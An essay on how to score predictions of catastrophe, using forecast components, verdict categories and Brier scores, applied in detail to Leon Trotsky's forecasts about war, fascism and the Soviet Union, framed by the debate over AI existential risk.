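# Predictions of Catastrophe and What Became of Them, from Leon Trotsky to AI Risk

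## What a prediction of catastrophe is and how to score one

A prediction of catastrophe is a claim that a future event will kill or ruin vast numbers of people. Between the two world wars, Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution, predicted a second world war, the advance of fascism and the collapse of capitalism. Later writers predicted nuclear war, mass famine, the exhaustion of raw materials and ruinous pollution. Some researchers now warn of an existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its prospects.

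People often reply to warnings about AI that many have predicted doom, the world is still here, and the latest prediction therefore deserves little belief. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, argues this way from a century of war scares. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* reaches the same conclusion from past fears about self-replicating nanomachines and genetically modified food: "We're still here." Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately, but takes the number of predictions as a sign that they share some pattern.

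The argument returned to the news in September 2026. That month, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%, a figure the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called "not unreasonable". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported that in the same month Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival AI companies, backed calls to slow development.

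Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that one unfounded fear proves only that fears are sometimes unfounded, which everybody already knew. He argues that drawing a rule of thumb from past failures would require showing that false alarms are more common than dangers people wrongly ignored, and he doubts that anyone has done so. Comparing those frequencies requires a way to tell whether a given prediction failed and a way to count the cases.

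### The five parts of a forecast

A claim about the future is a forecast only if a later observer could judge it true or false. A complete forecast has five parts: an event, a date, a probability, any condition on which it depends, and a mechanism, the chain of causes that would produce the event. Suppose that in 2026 an agronomist writes about an island where every farmer grows the same variety of wheat. Unless the farmers switch to a resistant variety by 2030, she writes, there is a 70% chance that the annual harvest will fall below 200,000 tonnes, half its present size, at least once by the end of 2035. She expects this because a new strain of rust fungus can infect the variety they grow.

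If she leaves out the event and writes only that the island's wheat "faces disaster", people can keep arguing over whether one poor harvest was the disaster. Tournament organisers take care to prevent such arguments. The instructions for writing questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) require a definition of every relevant term and a source that will settle the answer at the deadline. For a question about whether a number will pass a threshold, the writer must also give the number's current value.

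A forecast without a date can never fail. Mueller quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war". Morgenthau named an event and a mechanism (an international system too unstable to survive "for long") and was clearly confident, but he gave no date more precise than "for long". After 47 years it is reasonable to count this as a miss, though a defender could still ask for more time. A very distant date causes a similar problem. The blogger Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, found that most of what Jacque Fresco forecast in 1969 is still too far in the future to judge.

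Leaving out the probability makes a prediction hard to score, because people who agree on a phrase may not agree on what it means. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for American intelligence analysts, Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate from 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. If no attack came, the same sentence would be a decent forecast if it meant 20% and a bad one if it meant 80%.

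A conditional warning is a claim that a disaster will follow unless people do something, or if some other event occurs first. If the island's farmers switch varieties and the harvest holds up, a reader who remembers only "the wheat will fail" will unfairly mark the agronomist wrong, because she predicted failure only if they didn't switch. Forecasters can also abuse conditions by adding one after a prediction fails, so a condition should count only if it appears in the original text.

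The mechanism is the only part of a prediction that a scorer doesn't need, but it helps us learn from the result. If drought halves the harvest in 2033, the agronomist's prediction counts as correct, but the result doesn't support her account of the fungus and shouldn't improve her reputation as a judge of plant disease.

Official practice covers part of this list. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for American intelligence analysts, calls for clarity about the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome, so that others can later assess the judgment for accuracy. Published estimates of AI risk often differ on these points. The Irish Times contrasts two of them. In 2023, nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, while a larger study, including 89 superforecasters (people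 with top records in scored forecasting tournaments), arrived at 0.38% for extinction by the end of this century. The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes the gap as a sign that "we are clueless". She may be right, but the two figures concern different events and deadlines a hundred years apart, so the gap overstates the disagreement by an unknown amount.

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that won a forecasting tournament funded by the US government between 2011 and 2015. One question it answered, cited in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The answer is easy to check, but few people worry about that question. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the project with Barbara Mellers, acknowledged this problem in a class published by Edge (2015).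 He said that questions that can be settled rigorously tend to be "micro", while the debates people care about are "macro", and he proposed using clusters of small questions to get at a large one. Most famous predictions of catastrophe are macro, so anyone who scores them has to supply some of the missing precision.

### Five verdicts

Five verdicts cover what can become of a forecast.

| Verdict | When it applies | The wheat forecast |
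|---|---|---|
| Happened | The event occurred as described, by the date | The harvest of 2032 is 150,000 tonnes |
| Happened in part | Something of the kind occurred, but smaller, later or in fewer places | The harvest drops to 250,000 tonnes, or collapses only in 2038 |
| Did not happen | The date passed without the event | Every harvest stays near 400,000 tonnes |
| Averted | The event did not occur because people acted on the warning | Farmers switch varieties, and the fungus arrives but does little harm |
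| Still open | The date has not yet come | It is 2031 and the harvests have been normal |

"Averted" needs more evidence than the other four because it depends on what would have happened if people had ignored the warning, which nobody observed. On the island, good evidence would be a neighbouring island that kept the old variety and lost its crop, or field trials in which the fungus destroyed the old wheat and spared the new. Without such evidence, we can't rule out that the fungus never came and the farmers paid for new seed they didn't need.

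People make this mistake in both directions. When a precaution works, little harm follows, and many conclude that the danger was small to begin with. Disaster planners call this the preparedness paradox. Forecasters whose disasters did not happen are tempted instead to say that their warnings saved everyone. Mueller's own essay shows how hard it is to tell the two cases apart. He counts the absence of nuclear war against those who predicted it, but in the same passage he agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." The absence of war could mean that restraint kept the peace or that the danger was never great. Some of the warnings may belong under "averted" in the first case, and they belong under "did not happen" in the second.

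A forecaster can get full credit for an averted disaster only if the warning was conditional. Morgenthau said that he did not believe anything could be done to prevent the war, so he would be wrong even if diplomacy were proved to have prevented it. A condition can also lapse for unrelated reasons, as when the farmers switch because the new seed is cheaper. The disaster then does not happen, but the forecast was never tested, so a fair scorer leaves it out. If a forecast of extinction came true, there would probably be nobody left to record it, as The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* points out.

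### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A list of verdicts alone does not show whether somebody forecasts well, because some events are easier to predict than others. The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If rust has halved the harvest in 2 of 40 comparable ten-year periods, the base rate is 5%, and the agronomist needs a good reason to put the probability at 70%. Her mechanism is supposed to provide that reason.

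It is hard to decide which past cases are "comparable". The cases chosen are called the reference class, and the choice can decide the answer. TechCentral.ie compares AI with earlier scares over new technologies, while Alexander notes that people who make the argument also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. The base rate is zero for predictions that the whole world will end, but a class of predictions of mass death has to include the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. TechCentral.ie concedes that the present alarm differs from earlier ones in that much of it comes from the people who build the technology.

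Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones, since rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but he was far too confident, since it rained only about half the time when he gave a probability of 80% or higher.

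Brier also proposed the score that now bears his name. In the version used here, it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original formula adds the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores are exactly twice as large.

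Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *q* but announces *p*. His expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

People who predict catastrophe seldom give numbers, so a scorer has to translate their words into probabilities. "Inevitable", for example, could be scored as 95%, which is close to the values given for similar terms. Kent set "almost certain" at 93%, give or take 6 points, and ODNI puts it at 95 to 99%. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, and over 90% of both groups took an unqualified "will" to mean 90 to 100 chances in 100. O'Brien's *Words or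 Numbers*, a survey on the language of general practice, reports a median of 95% for "certain". Neither Kent's chart nor Wark's list contains "inevitable", and a strict reader would say that it means 100%, but 95% gives the forecaster a little room for error.

If "inevitable" is read as 95%, a forecast scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 when the event happens and (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 when it does not. If a share *m* of such forecasts fails, the average score is 0.0025 + 0.9*m*. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. The two are equal when *m* is 0.275, so a forecaster who calls events inevitable does worse than one who always answers 50% if more than 27.5% of those events fail to happen. The exact probability assigned to "inevitable" matters little here, since the break-even point is 30% at a probability of 90% and 25% at 100%.

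Always answering 50% is easy to beat, however. In Brier's own example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. Always answering 30%, the base rate, would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, so the forecaster knew more than how often it rains. For rare events, the base rate is much harder to beat. If a type of disaster strikes in 5% of cases, answering 5% every time scores 0.0475. Answering 0% every time scores 0.05, which is almost as good, even though it misses every disaster. The Brier score also doesn't account for how many people die when a forecast is wrong.

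Low probabilities are also hard to judge from a single outcome. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave AI a 10% chance of destroying it can claim that they were "90 percent right". Their Brier score would be 0.01, and somebody who had said 1% would score 0.0001, both very close to the perfect score of 0. It takes many forecasts at 10% to see whether about one in ten comes true, and nobody can run that test on the end of humanity. Forecasters who make such claims can still build a record on smaller questions.

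### Why lists of failed predictions give no failure rate

Collections of bad predictions are easy to find. The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026)* labels its entries either "Closed (falsified)" or "Open", so it has no label for a prediction that came true on time. One entry is the claim by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be world chess champion by 1968. The entry is marked closed, although a computer did take the title in 1997.

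A collection of failed predictions does not show how often predictions fail, even if every item in it is accurate. Suppose 60 predictions of disaster failed and a collector finds them all. The failure rate is 86% if people made 70 such predictions in total, but 10% if they made 600. The collection is the same in both cases because it does not count the other predictions.

Lists of disasters that people failed to take seriously have the same defect. Alexander gives one that includes tobacco and leaded petrol, but only to show that examples exist on both sides. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who shares Alexander's view that AI is dangerous, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander once found the story persuasive, but came to see that it is no better evidence about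 AI than a failed panic over coffee. How much weight an example deserves depends on how it was chosen, and one that the speaker went looking for deserves almost none.

The remedy is to settle the list before looking at the outcomes. Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list he had no part in making, and all of them turned out to have poor records. He then added several forecasters from memory because he wanted some accurate ones for contrast, and he warns that this second group may be biased. His results do not apply directly to predictions of catastrophe, since many of his futurists were optimists who expected technology to solve nearly everything.

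Even with a fixed list of predictions, the score can depend on who grades it. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded that list as it stood when Diamandis wrote and got 7%.

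## Trotsky's predictions and what happened

Leon Trotsky led the workers' council of the Russian capital during the revolution of 1905, organised the communist seizure of power in 1917 and founded the Red Army. In 1925 he chaired the technical and scientific board of Soviet industry, which made him head of all the country's scientific institutions. By then he was losing a struggle for power to Joseph Stalin, who expelled him from the Soviet Union in 1929. He reached Mexico in 1937, and the following year his supporters founded the Fourth International, a small federation of communist groups opposed to Stalin. The socialist writer Tony Cliff recounts in *Trotsky* that on 20 August 1940 an agent who had worked his way into the household smashed Trotsky's skull with a pickaxe. Trotsky died the next day.

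Trotsky thought a theory should prove itself by its predictions. In a 1925 speech to chemists, published in English as *Dialectical Materialism and Science* (1940), he said that the significance of science was "To know in order to foresee". He admired Dmitri Mendeleev for predicting three unknown elements from gaps in the periodic table, but faulted him for believing that conferences of the great powers would end war. Marxism, he claimed, had an "insuperable power of historical foresight". He was more modest in 1929, when he wrote that historical forecasts, unlike those of astronomy, "are always conditional" (quoted in The Charnel-House's *Marxism and historical predictions*). Scoring his forecasts therefore holds him to a standard he accepted, as long as the scoring takes their conditions into account.

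### Atomic energy and the next war

On 1 March 1926 Trotsky gave a speech in Moscow to the Society of Friends of Radio, published as *Radio, Science, Technique and Society* (Trotsky, 1927). He began with an example of how timid technical forecasts can be. In 1902 the novelist H. G. Wells, who thought himself daring in such matters, had expected an aeroplane fit for war by about 1950, but armies were flying them within a dozen years.

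Trotsky then said that the greatest task of physics was to release the energy inside the atom, which could then replace coal and oil. He admitted that a good physicist could explain this better, but said it was "not at all a hopeless task". Eight years later, in December 1934, Albert Einstein told reporters in Pittsburgh that attempts to release atomic energy looked fruitless, and compared them to shooting at birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in 1938, a reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, and American atomic bombs destroyed two Japanese cities in 1945.

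Trotsky was right and Einstein was wrong, but Trotsky deserves less credit than that suggests. "Not hopeless" fits any probability above zero, and he gave no date. Einstein correctly judged the methods of his day, which consumed far more energy than they released. Trotsky knew too little physics to see the obstacles. He claimed only that it would become possible to replace coal and oil, and nuclear power stations now produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity.

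Trotsky was more definite about war. Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, had just said in Berlin that sending pictures by radio waves would help end the age of militarism. Trotsky called this absurd, since Napoleon's soldiers could see their enemies and had fought them anyway. He also recalled that writers had expected aircraft to abolish war by making it ruinous for whole populations, but aircraft had made it crueller. He said there was "no doubt" that a "still more frightful and bloody chapter" was about to begin. This forecast came true, as the Second World War killed at least three times as many people as the First. He also gave a reason for it, arguing that any invention serves the class that controls it and that a warlike ruling class will use it for war. But he never suggested that atomic energy might become a weapon.

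In the speech, Trotsky also made a poor forecast that science in a socialist society would advance for centuries "without zig-zags, breaks or failures". In a 1938 foreword to his chemistry speech, he admitted that his hopes for Soviet democracy and science had not come true and that the regime was having a disastrous influence on the natural sciences. He could reply that Stalin's state was not the socialist society he had in mind, in which case nobody has tested the forecast.

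### Nineteen claims from two interviews

Trotsky wrote so much that a hand-picked list could make him look like a prophet or a fool, so it is fairer to score every prediction in a single document. *Forecasts by Leon Trotsky* (1942) contains two interviews, one from 18 March 1939 with Sybil Vincent of the London *Daily Herald* and one from 14 February 1940 with the journalist Julius Klyman. This choice is not quite neutral, because his followers printed the interviews in March 1942, when they knew that a world war had come and that Hitler had kept attacking, though not how the war would end.

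The table lists every claim definite enough to check. It leaves out insults, exhortations and remarks about what would have happened if the Spanish revolution had won. It also leaves out Trotsky's description of a socialist Europe that frees its colonies and welcomes a reformed Soviet Union, because no socialist Europe came into being. The table counts repeated claims once. The verdict on three claims depends on what he meant, and the table marks these "depends on the reading".

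| Claim | Wording | Condition | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **March 1939** | | | | |
| 1. A world war is coming | "inevitable" | No revolution prevents it | War began in September 1939 | Happened |
| 2. The war will cause a world revolution | "absolute inevitability" | Workers are not "taken unawares" | Communists took power in Eastern Europe and China, but in no advanced Western country | Happened in part |
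| 3. The war will bring down capitalism | "absolute inevitability" | As above | Capitalist economies boomed after the war | Did not happen |
| 4. German workers will soon recover and break Hitler's hold | "I think we can expect that" | None | Allied armies destroyed the regime | Did not happen |
| 5. The war will bring only oppression and reaction to both camps | Categorical | None | Democracy survived in Britain and America and returned to Western Europe | Did not happen |
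| 6. Britain and France will gain nothing from the war | "can bring nothing to them" | None | Both ended on the winning side, poorer, and soon lost their empires | Happened |
| 7. Fascism will conquer France | "inevitably" | No socialist revolution "in time" | The authoritarian Vichy regime ruled under German domination until 1944 | Happened in part |
| 8. Fascism will conquer Britain | "inevitably" | As above | Britain remained a democracy | Did not happen |
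| 9. Fascism will conquer the United States | "inevitably" | As above | The United States remained a democracy | Did not happen |
| **February 1940** | | | | |
| 10. Neutral mediators will not bring peace soon | "I don't believe for a minute" | None | The fighting spread within two months | Happened |
| 11. Hitler will have to keep attacking | "Hitler cannot stop" | None | He invaded France that May and the Soviet Union a year later | Happened |
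| 12. The Allies will have to fight on | "cannot stop either" | They do not choose "voluntary suicide" | Britain fought on, but France signed an armistice in June 1940 | Happened in part |
| 13. The war will last until it exhausts civilisation's resources or revolution ends it | Categorical | None | The Allies won by force of arms, and American output rose sharply during the war | Did not happen |
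| 14. Britain's plans for peace will come to nothing | "unrealizable" | None | No monarchy returned to Germany or Austria, and Europe made no general agreement on raw materials | Happened |
| 15. Nobody can dismember Germany without wrecking its industry and killing much of its population | "it would be necessary" | None | The victors divided Germany, which reunited in 1990 | Depends on the reading |
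| 16. Allied promises of independence to small nations are empty | "entirely devoid of content" | Great powers still dominate | Norway and the Netherlands regained independence, while Moscow controlled Poland and annexed the Baltic states | Depends on the reading |
| 17. Europe will not accept German rule, which would bring new bloodshed | "unavoidably" | Germany dominates Europe | Resistance movements fought the occupiers from Yugoslavia to Warsaw | Happened |
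| 18. No present government will survive the war | "None" | None | Hitler, Chamberlain and Daladier fell, but Stalin did not | Depends on the reading |
| 19. Civilisation is doomed without a planned world economy | "doomed" | No such economy arises | Western Europe recovered and integrated under capitalism | Did not happen |

Six claims came true, seven did not, and the other six could be judged either way. Claim 18 is an example of the last group. If "present governments" means the cabinets of Britain, France and Germany in February 1940, whose peace plans Trotsky had been discussing, he was right about all of them. Neville Chamberlain and Édouard Daladier were out of office by the middle of May 1940, and Hitler killed himself in 1945. Taken literally, the claim is false, because Stalin ruled until 1953 and William Lyon Mackenzie King, who took Canada into the war in 1939, was still prime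 minister three years after it ended.

Read strictly, Trotsky's claim about Germany was wrong, because the victors split the country without killing a large part of its people or destroying most of its factories. A defender can reply that Trotsky was discussing a French wish to undo the unification of 1871, that nobody restored the small German states, and that the division the victors did impose lasted only 41 years after the two republics were founded. Trotsky's phrase "easier said than done" supports this defense better than the sentence before it does.

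Trotsky's prediction of world revolution is harder to classify, though counting it as a success is very generous. By 1950 communist governments ruled about a third of humanity, and without the war they would probably have ruled far fewer people. But the Red Army installed most of those in Eastern Europe, and the Chinese communists won with a peasant army. Trotsky had expected workers to overthrow capitalism in the industrial countries, and his Fourth International took power nowhere.

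For the Brier score, the categorical claims count as 95%, like "inevitable", so each scores 0.0025 or 0.9025. Only the forecast about German workers is softer. At 75%, the value Sherman Kent gave to "probable", its failure scores 0.5625. The generous reading counts all six doubtful claims as correct:

(12 × 0.0025 + 6 × 0.9025 + 0.5625) / 19 = 0.32

The strict reading counts all six as wrong:

(6 × 0.0025 + 12 × 0.9025 + 0.5625) / 19 = 0.60

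Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

Several of these choices can be disputed. Trotsky promises world revolution with "absolute inevitability", then immediately adds that it is "only necessary" that workers not be taken by surprise again. This condition is in the original text, so it should count, but it is hard to see how anyone could tell that workers were ready except by seeing them make a revolution. If we accept the condition anyway and drop claims 2 and 3 as untested, his scores improve to 0.30 and 0.56. The scores are the same if we instead keep those claims but count fascism in France, Britain and the United States as one failed forecast. Making both changes gives 0.28 and 0.52. Even if we read every categorical statement as meaning only 80%, which is weaker than "inevitable", the generous score for all nineteen claims would be 0.26.

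So the conclusion that Trotsky was overconfident doesn't depend on any one verdict. Being overconfident is different from being usually wrong, and on the generous reading 12 of his 19 claims came true. A forecaster with that record who had given each claim a 65% chance would have scored about 0.23.

### Hitler, Stalin and the Jews

Trotsky's reputation for foresight rests mainly on what he wrote about Nazi Germany. In late 1931, the Nazis were already the second-largest party in the German parliament, but the German Communist Party was treating the Social Democrats as its main enemy. From exile in Turkey, Trotsky urged the two parties to fight Hitler together and warned that a Nazi government would crush the workers' organisations and go to war with the Soviet Union. Hitler took office in January 1933, had eliminated both parties by that summer, and invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. In 1933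 Trotsky also wrote that a new European war was a matter of years rather than decades. He expected it once Germany had rearmed, unless Germans stopped Hitler first. War came six years later. His forecast included an event, a rough date, a condition and a mechanism, and lacked only a probability.

Trotsky also foresaw the pact between Hitler and Stalin. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, which ruined Stalin's policy of allying with the democracies. In *Trotsky Predicts Stalin Will Now Seek an Understanding with Hitler*, Trotsky (1938) wrote that "We may now expect with certainty" that Soviet diplomats would try to seek closer relations with Germany. The archive that hosts the article dates it to 1 October, while Cliff dates it to 22 September. Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact about eleven months later, on 23 August 1939.

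Trotsky predicted an attempt at an understanding that would require "new retreats and capitulations" by Moscow. The agreement that followed went further, and instead gave Stalin eastern Poland and a free hand in the Baltic states. *The real, as distinct from the mythical, disputes in the Fourth International* (Matgamna, 2010) describes the result as a comprehensive alliance. Trotsky's admirers less often mention his second forecast, made in the same sentence, that the retreats could "only bring nearer" the collapse of Stalin's regime. Stalin held power until he died in 1953, and the regime lasted until 1991.

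The first forecast deserves some credit, although according to Cliff, Trotsky had been arguing since 1933 that Stalin was looking for a deal with Hitler, and a forecast repeated for that long has more chances to come true. In 1938, however, he tied it to a particular event and said "now". He was early that autumn, but the idea was common by the following spring. In an article of 6 March 1939, which appears in Swedish as *Vad ligger bakom Stalins försök att nå en överenskommelse med Hitler*, he remarked that newspapers had been reporting secret talks between Berlin and Moscow for some time.

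On 22 December 1938, six weeks after Nazi mobs burned synagogues and wrecked Jewish shops across Germany, Trotsky wrote that it was easy to imagine what awaited the Jews if a world war broke out. Even without a war, he continued, the next stage of reaction "signifies with certainty the physical extermination of the Jews" (Trotsky, 1945, in the posthumous collection *On the Jewish Problem*). Germany and its collaborators later murdered about six million Jews, some two-thirds of Europe's Jews.

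Trotsky was not the only one to predict this. The Charnel-House argues that few people at the time would have dared to, and that may be true of the general public. But five weeks before Trotsky's letter, Socialist Appeal, the paper of his American followers, published *Let the Refugees into U.S* (1938), which said that the Nazis hardly bothered to conceal their aim, "the physical extermination of every Jew in Great-Germany". Trotsky's prediction was broader, covering all Jews and not only those under German rule.

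The forecast should count as one that happened, although parts of Trotsky's reasoning were less accurate. He expected the killing to grow out of a worldwide decay of capitalism, and thought that a fascist victory in France would produce violent antisemitism everywhere, "above all in the United States". In fact one state, Germany, and its helpers carried out the murders in the territory its armies reached. Because the war came, nobody can say whether the extermination would have happened without one. The letter, which also appealed for money for the Fourth International, told Jewish readers that only revolutionary struggle could save them, but Allied armies ended the genocide.

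Trotsky's other forecasts about the Jews were less successful. In January 1937 he told reporters that as a young man he had expected Jews to assimilate and the "Jewish question" to disappear more or less by itself, but that the last quarter of a century had not confirmed this. In July 1940 he warned that military events "may well" turn Palestine into "a bloody trap" for several hundred thousand Jews. British forces stopped the German advance in Egypt in 1942, so the danger he had in mind did not reach them. "May well" is a cautious phrase, and if it is read as an even chance, the squared error for this forecast is only 0.25.

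### The future of the Soviet Union

In *The Revolution Betrayed*, which he finished in 1936, Trotsky considered what would become of the state he had helped to create. He believed that the Soviet Union was stuck between capitalism and socialism. The state owned the factories, but an uncontrolled caste of officials, which he called the bureaucracy, owned the state in practice and took the best of everything. He described three possibilities. Workers might overthrow the officials and keep the planned economy. A capitalist party might overthrow them and restore private property, with willing help from many officials and factory directors. Or the officials might stay in power, in which case they would eventually try to become owners, because a director could not leave his post to his children as he could leave shares. He concluded that this third possibility would lead back to one of the first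 two.

This is mostly a list of possibilities, and a list that includes both socialism and capitalism is difficult to prove wrong. But Trotsky also made a more definite prediction. He wrote that if the regime fell and no new socialist power replaced it, the country would return to capitalism "with a catastrophic decline of industry and culture". The regime fell in 1991, private owners took over most of industry, many former officials and managers profited greatly, and Russia's output shrank by about 40% in under a decade. Whether culture declined is more a matter of opinion. International Viewpoint's *Analyzing the society of the disconcerting lie* concludes that events essentially confirmed his predictions, though later than he had expected. His followers have argued about 1991 ever since, but his forecast of what would follow a collapse has held up well.

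His timing was much worse. In *The Dual Character of the Workers' State*, a passage of the same book, he declined to say how Soviet society would develop over the next "three, five or 10 years". Three years later he was less careful. Trotsky (1939) wrote of "the approaching revolution in the USSR", and Cliff quotes him asking whether it made sense to call the bureaucracy a new ruling class if its downfall was "a few years or even a few months" away. The regime lasted another 52 years. He put it as a question, so it isn't a firm forecast, but his argument works only if he thought a quick collapse likely.

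He was just as wrong about how the Soviet Union would fare in the coming war. Trotsky wrote that if it "should remain only a war", with no revolution in the West, Soviet defeat "would be inevitable", because the capitalist countries were far stronger in industry and arms. Although these countries were rivals and might not seem likely to act together, he argued that they would always find a compromise to prevent a Soviet victory. He added that even a victorious Soviet Union would lose its state-owned economy unless there was a revolution, partly because its capitalist allies would use its difficulties to force that economy open.

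There was no revolution in the West, so the condition of Trotsky's forecast was met. The United States and Britain sent the Soviet Union weapons and food, the Red Army took Berlin, and state ownership spread to half of Europe. This was his third confident forecast in a row to fail, and all three were about events less than ten years away.

Trotsky's predictions about other countries in the same pages were more accurate. He thought that Hitler had a smaller chance of winning a war than Kaiser Wilhelm II had had, and that only a revolution could spare Germany another defeat. Germany surrendered in May 1945. He wrote that war would bring Japan "the greatest of social catastrophes". Japan lost its empire, and bombing destroyed most of its big cities, but it didn't have the social upheaval from below that he seems to have expected. He also wrote that the rulers of Poland, who were manoeuvring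 between France and Germany, would hasten the war and die in it. Germany and the Soviet Union destroyed the Polish state in five weeks in 1939, and the old ruling class never recovered power.

In the 1920s Trotsky expected a conflict between Britain and the United States for world domination, but the two countries became close allies. A commenter at The Charnel-House nominates his "coming Anglo-American war" as perhaps the best example of a bad Marxist prediction.

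### Near events and whole systems

The two interviews allow a rough test of whether Trotsky was better at predicting what governments would do next than what would become of capitalism. Eleven of the nineteen claims concern what particular states, armies and nations would do or suffer in the war and its settlement (claims 1, 6 and 10 to 18). The other eight concern the fate of capitalism, democracy, the working class or civilisation.

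| | Happened | Doubtful | Did not happen | Brier score, generous | Brier score, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and the war (11 claims) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Whole systems (8 claims) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The gap is large on both readings, and it doesn't depend much on which forecasts go in which group. The forecast about German workers could go in the first group, since Trotsky expected them to recover soon, but moving it changes the generous scores only to 0.12 and 0.65.

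There are reasons to discount the result, though. Some of the successes were easy. Three days after German troops marched into Prague, when many people expected a world war, Trotsky predicted one. Four of his six clear successes are predictions that other people's hopes would fail: those of the neutral mediators, of the British government, of Germany in occupied Europe, and of Britain and France as victors. Ambitious plans for a continent at war usually fail, so predicting this doesn't take much insight. Trotsky's failed predictions may amount to one big mistake counted several times, because nearly all eight claims about systems follow from the belief that capitalism had reached its end. And anyone scoring Trotsky already knows the outcomes, and can unintentionally sort claims in a way that favours the expected answer.

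His other writings support the distinction only in part. He correctly predicted Hitler's rise and pact with Stalin, which were near political events. But he was wrong about other near political events when he predicted a Soviet defeat, a capitalist front against Moscow and an Anglo-American conflict. If his accuracy depended on distance in time or scale, he should have done better on these than on the consequences of a Soviet collapse that was still 55 years away.

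## Why some of Trotsky's predictions failed and how his followers responded

Trotsky's failed forecasts about capitalism, fascism and world revolution share one chain of reasoning. He thought capitalism could no longer develop production, so its crises would keep deepening. The crises would drive capitalist states to war with each other, and the war would drive their workers to revolt. The psychologist Philip Tetlock would call Trotsky a hedgehog, his term for a forecaster who derives so much from one big idea.

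### From stagnation to revolution

Trotsky (1939), in *The USSR in War*, blamed the crisis of capitalism on private property and national borders. In the Marxist account he relied on, industry could make more than workers could afford to buy and had outgrown the market of any single country. He had already drawn the political conclusion in the 1938 founding programme of the Fourth International, which ruled out "systematic social reforms" and any rise in the masses' living standards (quoted in Cliff, *Trotskyism after Trotsky*). If that was right, workers who only wanted better pay would have to overthrow capitalism to get it.

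When war broke out in 1939, Trotsky took it as proof that society could no longer live under capitalism. In October 1938 he had written that workers would turn against a war within its first months and desert the socialist and communist parties, leaving only the Fourth International to lead them. He predicted that millions would follow its programme within ten years.

He reasoned similarly about the Soviet Union. He argued that Stalin's officials held power because goods were scarce and capitalist enemies surrounded the country. Scarcity meant someone had to police who got what, and the foreign threat let the officials pose as the nation's defenders. He thought world revolution would end both conditions and the officials' rule, but that without it capitalism would return. In 1935 he compared the regime to a ball balanced on the point of a pyramid, which has to roll down one side or the other.

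Trotsky saw Stalin's purges as a sign that the regime's end was near, since the tsars had also carried out large purges as their fall approached. His opponent Bruno R., an Italian who had once supported the Fourth International, took the same purges as proof that the officials had become a true ruling class. Because the purges fit both interpretations, we can't use them to determine whether the regime was in its last years or consolidating its power.

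Trotsky's chain of predictions failed at the first step. Cliff cites the economist Mike Kidron, who found that world capitalism grew twice as fast between 1950 and 1964 as between 1913 and 1950. Elsewhere in the book, Cliff gives figures showing that world output rose by 5.4% a year from 1950 to 1963 and by 6% a year from 1963 to 1973, which would bring it to about three and a half times its 1950 level. There were also reforms. Under the British Labour government of 1945 to 1951, unemployment stayed very low except during a fuel crisis in the winter of 1947, when it reached 3%. In June 1951, 3.5 million more people had jobs than six years earlier, although many of them had been in the armed forces in 1945.

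The war therefore supported Trotsky's theory less than he believed. It came as he had predicted, but capitalism, which he thought was dying, recovered within a few years, so capitalist states can evidently fight a world war without being near their end.

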